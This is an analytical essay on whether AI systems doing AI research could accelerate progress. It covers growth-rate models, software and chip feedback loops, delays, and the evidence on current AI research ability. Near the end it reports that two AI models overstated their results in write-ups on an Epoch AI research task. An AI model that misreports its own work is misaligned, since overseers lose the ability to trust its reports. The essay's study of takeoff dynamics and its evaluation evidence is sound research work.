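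New computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, a flat budget would buy 49% more computing each year, and a budget cut by a third would buy about as much as the year before. Chip progress would barely slow at first, for the same reason that it barely speeds up in a boom. If companies held yearly chip research constant after it had grown by 4% a year for a long time, annual growth in FLOP per dollar would fall from 21% to 17% over five years.

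Algorithm research has no such cushion. In the earlier example, where yearly input grew at 100% for three years, cumulative input was growing by 83% a year. If companies had then frozen their budgets, that rate would have fallen to 24% within three more years. AI labs also rely more on outside investors than the large chip companies do, so a long financial slump would probably slow progress in algorithms well before it slowed progress in chips.

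## What changes if AI systems do the research?

Companies have so far set the research input in the law of motion from outside, by deciding how many researchers and chips to pay for. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI also adds to the research effort behind the next one. Progress could then keep speeding up even if budgets stayed the same.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research in a field, and the amount they can do is proportional to A, the level of the technology. If better algorithms halve the computation that an AI researcher needs, for example, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Putting A in place of research input, and letting θ absorb the constant, gives:

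growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × A^λ = θ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Growth continues at a constant rate if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1, though in that case the switch to AI researchers may still have given it a large initial boost.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since β is λ/r, this equals 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), so the result depends on crowding as well as on r:

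| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if λ is 1 | If λ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 (Davidson's value for algorithms) | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 5.2 (his value for chips) | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The 0.3 is Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, halved because only the labour half of their research input grows while computation stays fixed.

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If the first doubling takes a year and each one takes 0.87 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 5.8 years and infinitely many take 7.7. At 0.57, infinitely many take only 2.3 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real technology to become infinite. Researchers who use these models assume that something will stop the process first, but the formula could still be a good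 guide over many orders of magnitude. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β does.)

In this condition, r is the return to AI labour alone, since the loop adds nothing else. For algorithms, estimates of that return range from 0.4 to 1.4, depending on how much weight labour gets relative to computation, so past data don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Estimates for chips are far above 1, but they count equipment and test wafers as well as researchers.

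### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could help improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and methods for getting more out of finished models. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build and run the fabs, and mine and transport the raw materials.

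| Loop | Main wait | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a new technology into fabs, then many months to make enough chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10^5 |

Construction always delays the production loop and sometimes delays the chip technology loop. Fabs can start making a new design within weeks if it suits their existing process, though Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that fabs would need about a year to make as many of the new chips as there are existing AI chips. If a design depends on better lithography machines, ASML must first build the machines and a chipmaker must install them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the software loop to start first, because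 it needs no construction and AI companies already have the data and access they need to automate their own work.

They think the slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, so output keeps pace with input even without new discoveries, and any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1. They give chip technology a lower probability because its r of about 5 covers all inputs to hardware research, and extra thinking alone would achieve less. With the software and chip technology loops both running, they put the chance of acceleration at 75%, and with all three at 90%. They call these estimates very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

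These figures allow for quite different futures. If the first two loops are too weak, AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace while robots and fabs multiply, and becomes very fast only later. Software could instead quickly improve a thousandfold and then slow down until the chip industry catches up. In the fastest of their scenarios, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems find much faster ways to build fabs. This scenario depends on both r and how much intelligence can shorten construction.

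### Why a fixed delay rules out infinity

Suppose AI systems do all chip research, but a new design takes a year to reach the computers they run on. This year's research input then depends on last year's designs, and new discoveries can't increase the number of AI researchers for 12 months. In the integrated law of motion, a finite amount of research adds a finite amount to A^β, so as long as β is above zero, A is still finite at the end of the year. The same reasoning applies to every later year, so growth can keep accelerating, but A never becomes infinite.

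The delay makes less difference to the early years. Let r be 5.2 and λ be 1, and let FLOP per dollar be growing at 28% a year when AI takes over the research:

| Years after AI takes over | Improvement with no delay | Improvement with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 18-fold | 7-fold |
| 5 | Infinite since year 4.4 | 21-fold |
| 6 | – | 160-fold |
| 7 | – | 25,000-fold |

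The one-year delay postpones the explosion by two or three years. The formula is useless by the seventh year, because it gives an improvement far larger than the 200-fold gain that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated was possible in the energy efficiency of current chip technology.

Ord generalises this result using the generation time, his term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. For growth to become infinite, generation times have to shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Large gains per trip can't make up for a generation time that stops shrinking. In one of Ord's examples, a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If one step in the loop always takes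 three months, as a wafer's passage through a leading-edge fab does today, the doublings shorten to three months and stay there. Chip speed then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

Ord thinks AI as a whole is likely to follow roughly this pattern: its growth rate would climb from the human-driven level to a much higher machine-driven one, stay there for a while, and then fall as AI approached some limit. An observer couldn't tell from the climb alone whether progress would become infinite at some date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but a quantity that kept growing this way would still be finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

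The length of the minimum time an improvement takes matters more than whether a minimum exists. Changing an existing model's instructions or software tools can take seconds, while developing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day. They point out that populations of fruit flies, which have small brains, can double about that fast. This shows that biological computing hardware can be copied in days, but it is weak evidence about fabs, which have to make general-purpose chips with far finer control.

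### Software alone

Davidson and Houlden modelled the loop with the shortest wait. In their scenario, an AI workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast replaces a company's researchers, and the company's stock of chips never grows again. Three numbers drive the result:

- Software progress first speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The return to AI labour then lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
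- Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily to zero on the way there.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of an eightfold speed-up is lower than most of their evidence implied. Five AI researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they were asked directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden's own formula gave 15-fold. They chose a lower number partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest gains.

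In their simulations, the company has about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in ten or more. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent pace, with hardware and software combined. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress.

If every input to their formula is near its median, the first doubling of software after the eightfold speed-up takes 11 days, down from three months. With the limit ten orders of magnitude away, doublings shorten only to ten days before r drops below 1 and they lengthen again, so progress hardly accelerates after the initial jump. Software doubles about 22 times in the first year, compared with 4 times at the old pace. If the AI researchers never got any better, it would double 11 times. The improvement in AI researchers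 therefore matters a great deal, but mainly because it offsets the growing difficulty of research.

If software doubles every 11 days and training a new model takes three months, software doubles about eight times during the training run. The AI systems doing the research would therefore have been built with much older methods than the ones they have since discovered, though changes that need no retraining would reach them sooner. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the company retrains its models from scratch and spends part of its software gains on making training faster. They report that their broad conclusion held. That conclusion would be less secure if training runs had a minimum length that better algorithms couldn't reduce.

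### Linked software and hardware research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several kinds of research at once. Better software helps hardware researchers, better hardware helps software researchers, and a larger economy pays for more of both. They also allow for partial automation. If AI does a share f of the tasks in a field, doubling AI labour multiplies that field's research input by only 2^f, so a loop within one field accelerates when f times r is above 1.

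An earlier version, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), gives the condition for all the loops together with estimated values:

f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) + f(production of goods) + 0.5 × f(other research) > 1

The coefficients 1 and 5 are roughly the values of r for software and hardware. Automating all software research alone brings the total to 1, right at the boundary, and so does automating a fifth of hardware research alone. Most of the economy contributes much less because its research has lower returns. The slides give this as one reason tractors didn't cause an explosion, even though they led to more food, more people and eventually better tractors.

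The 2026 paper reports that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. On the earlier coefficients, this much automation gives a total of 1.33, which is 0.33 above the boundary, and hardware research supplies 0.25 of that excess. This reliance on hardware research is a weak point because, according to the slides, the model leaves out the time needed to build capacity and the extra cost of rapid expansion. In the model, better chip designs therefore start helping researchers before a fab could be built, unlike in the Full Takeoff Model. With a fixed delay in the hardware loop, only software could produce infinite growth within six years, and the slides' estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 1.3.

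The condition is more useful for judging whether growth would eventually speed up. Five per cent is a small amount of automation, and a delay doesn't change whether the total is above or below the boundary. The model also assumes that plentiful inputs can always make up for scarce ones. The 2026 paper drops this assumption in one extension and finds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

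### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, but this helps less and less as the company runs short of computation for experiments. Better taste continues to help because it gets more out of each experiment.

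The AI Futures Project compares how quickly ideas become harder to find with how quickly AI's research taste improves, instead of setting a single r. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. The AI company's supply of chips can still grow in the model, but AI doesn't design better chips or build fabs. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence comes only after more computation becomes available.

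Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, adjusts the model's output by hand. With his settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raises these to 30% and 60%. One of his main reasons is that AI could also automate hardware research, chip production and other parts of the economy. It makes sense to raise the three-year figure more, because hardware has longer lead times and can contribute little in the first year. But the model doesn't include these feedback loops, so the adjustment is a guess.

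METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a simpler model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research. By 2035, most simulations show AI efficiency rising between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold, and research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold. The paper concludes that AI could become extremely powerful without the complete automation of coding or the superhuman research taste that drives the AI Futures Project's fastest cases. The model assumes that computation and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so a long shortage of fabs would directly affect its forecast.

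### Experiments, limits and guesswork

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that computation for experiments is limited. This objection is strongest if researchers and experiments are complements. Chan and colleagues add that a shortage of training data could slow progress.

Defenders of the idea reply that AI researchers would change how they work. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs less computation. The slides on linked research note that an algorithm twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. If so, both inputs grow with the technology, and the relevant r is the one for labour and computation together. On Greenblatt's figures, that raises r from 0.9 to 1.5, from below the boundary to well above it. The reply works for experiments that only need to reach a given level of performance, but not for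 those that must use as much computation as the newest models, because a better algorithm doesn't let the company's chips perform more operations.

Another objection is that algorithms may have little room left to improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain uses roughly 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. They assume that the first AI able to replace AI researchers takes 10^28 FLOP to train, so matching the efficiency of human learning would save four orders of magnitude. They expect further gains because people learn from little data, and most of what they learn has nothing to do with their jobs. They say that much of this is guesswork, and they cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so an explosion of that size would equal about one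 year of ordinary progress, and further gains would depend on chips.

Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ord argues that unlimited effective compute wouldn't necessarily produce an AI that excels at every intellectual task. Recent training methods have worked best in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and ability could level off in others.

The estimates of r are too weak to settle whether progress would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's chance of about 60% that it would follows from their decision to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1. A range of the same width around Greenblatt's 0.9 would give 45%. The forecasts are also sensitive to how modellers represent automation. When the AI Futures Project revised its earlier model, its median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later,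 mostly because of changes to the model and much less because of new evidence.

### What AI researchers can do so far

All these models start from AI that can do most or all of the research. Epoch AI tested how close current systems are to this by asking them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI systems could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

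In the full report (Owen, 2026), the best result was 15% of the human method's gain, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. Their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent, since they may have remembered the idea.

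Epoch AI compared GPT-5.6 Sol, on a single task, with a technique that had worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to invent such a technique also fail, so the 15% doesn't mean that the model can do 15% of a researcher's job. Still, the result suggests that in autumn 2026 AI systems were weakest at what the AI Futures Project calls taste. The exaggerated write-ups would be a serious problem for a company that let AI choose its next experiments.

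The companies describe a larger role for AI in their own work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, and the text it generates per researcher has more than doubled. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Both accounts can be true alongside Epoch AI's result if AI makes most of the small decisions and people still have most of the rare, important ideas. The amount of text measures how much researchers use AI, and that use could double without any change in the pace of discovery. Better evidence may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder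 to measure.

There is less evidence on whether AI speeds up chip research. Chan and colleagues note that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, so the historical r of about 5 already includes some of this feedback. A forecaster who adds AI's help with chip design to that r may count some of the feedback twice.

There is no sign yet that fab construction is getting faster, since TSMC's 2026 figure for the time to construct a building is no lower than the American average of the 2010s. AI could probably save more time in the ramp to full output. If engineers need eight successive rounds of test wafers at three months each, the rounds take two years. An AI system that predicted the results well enough to eliminate half the rounds would save one of the four to five years that a new leading-edge fab takes.
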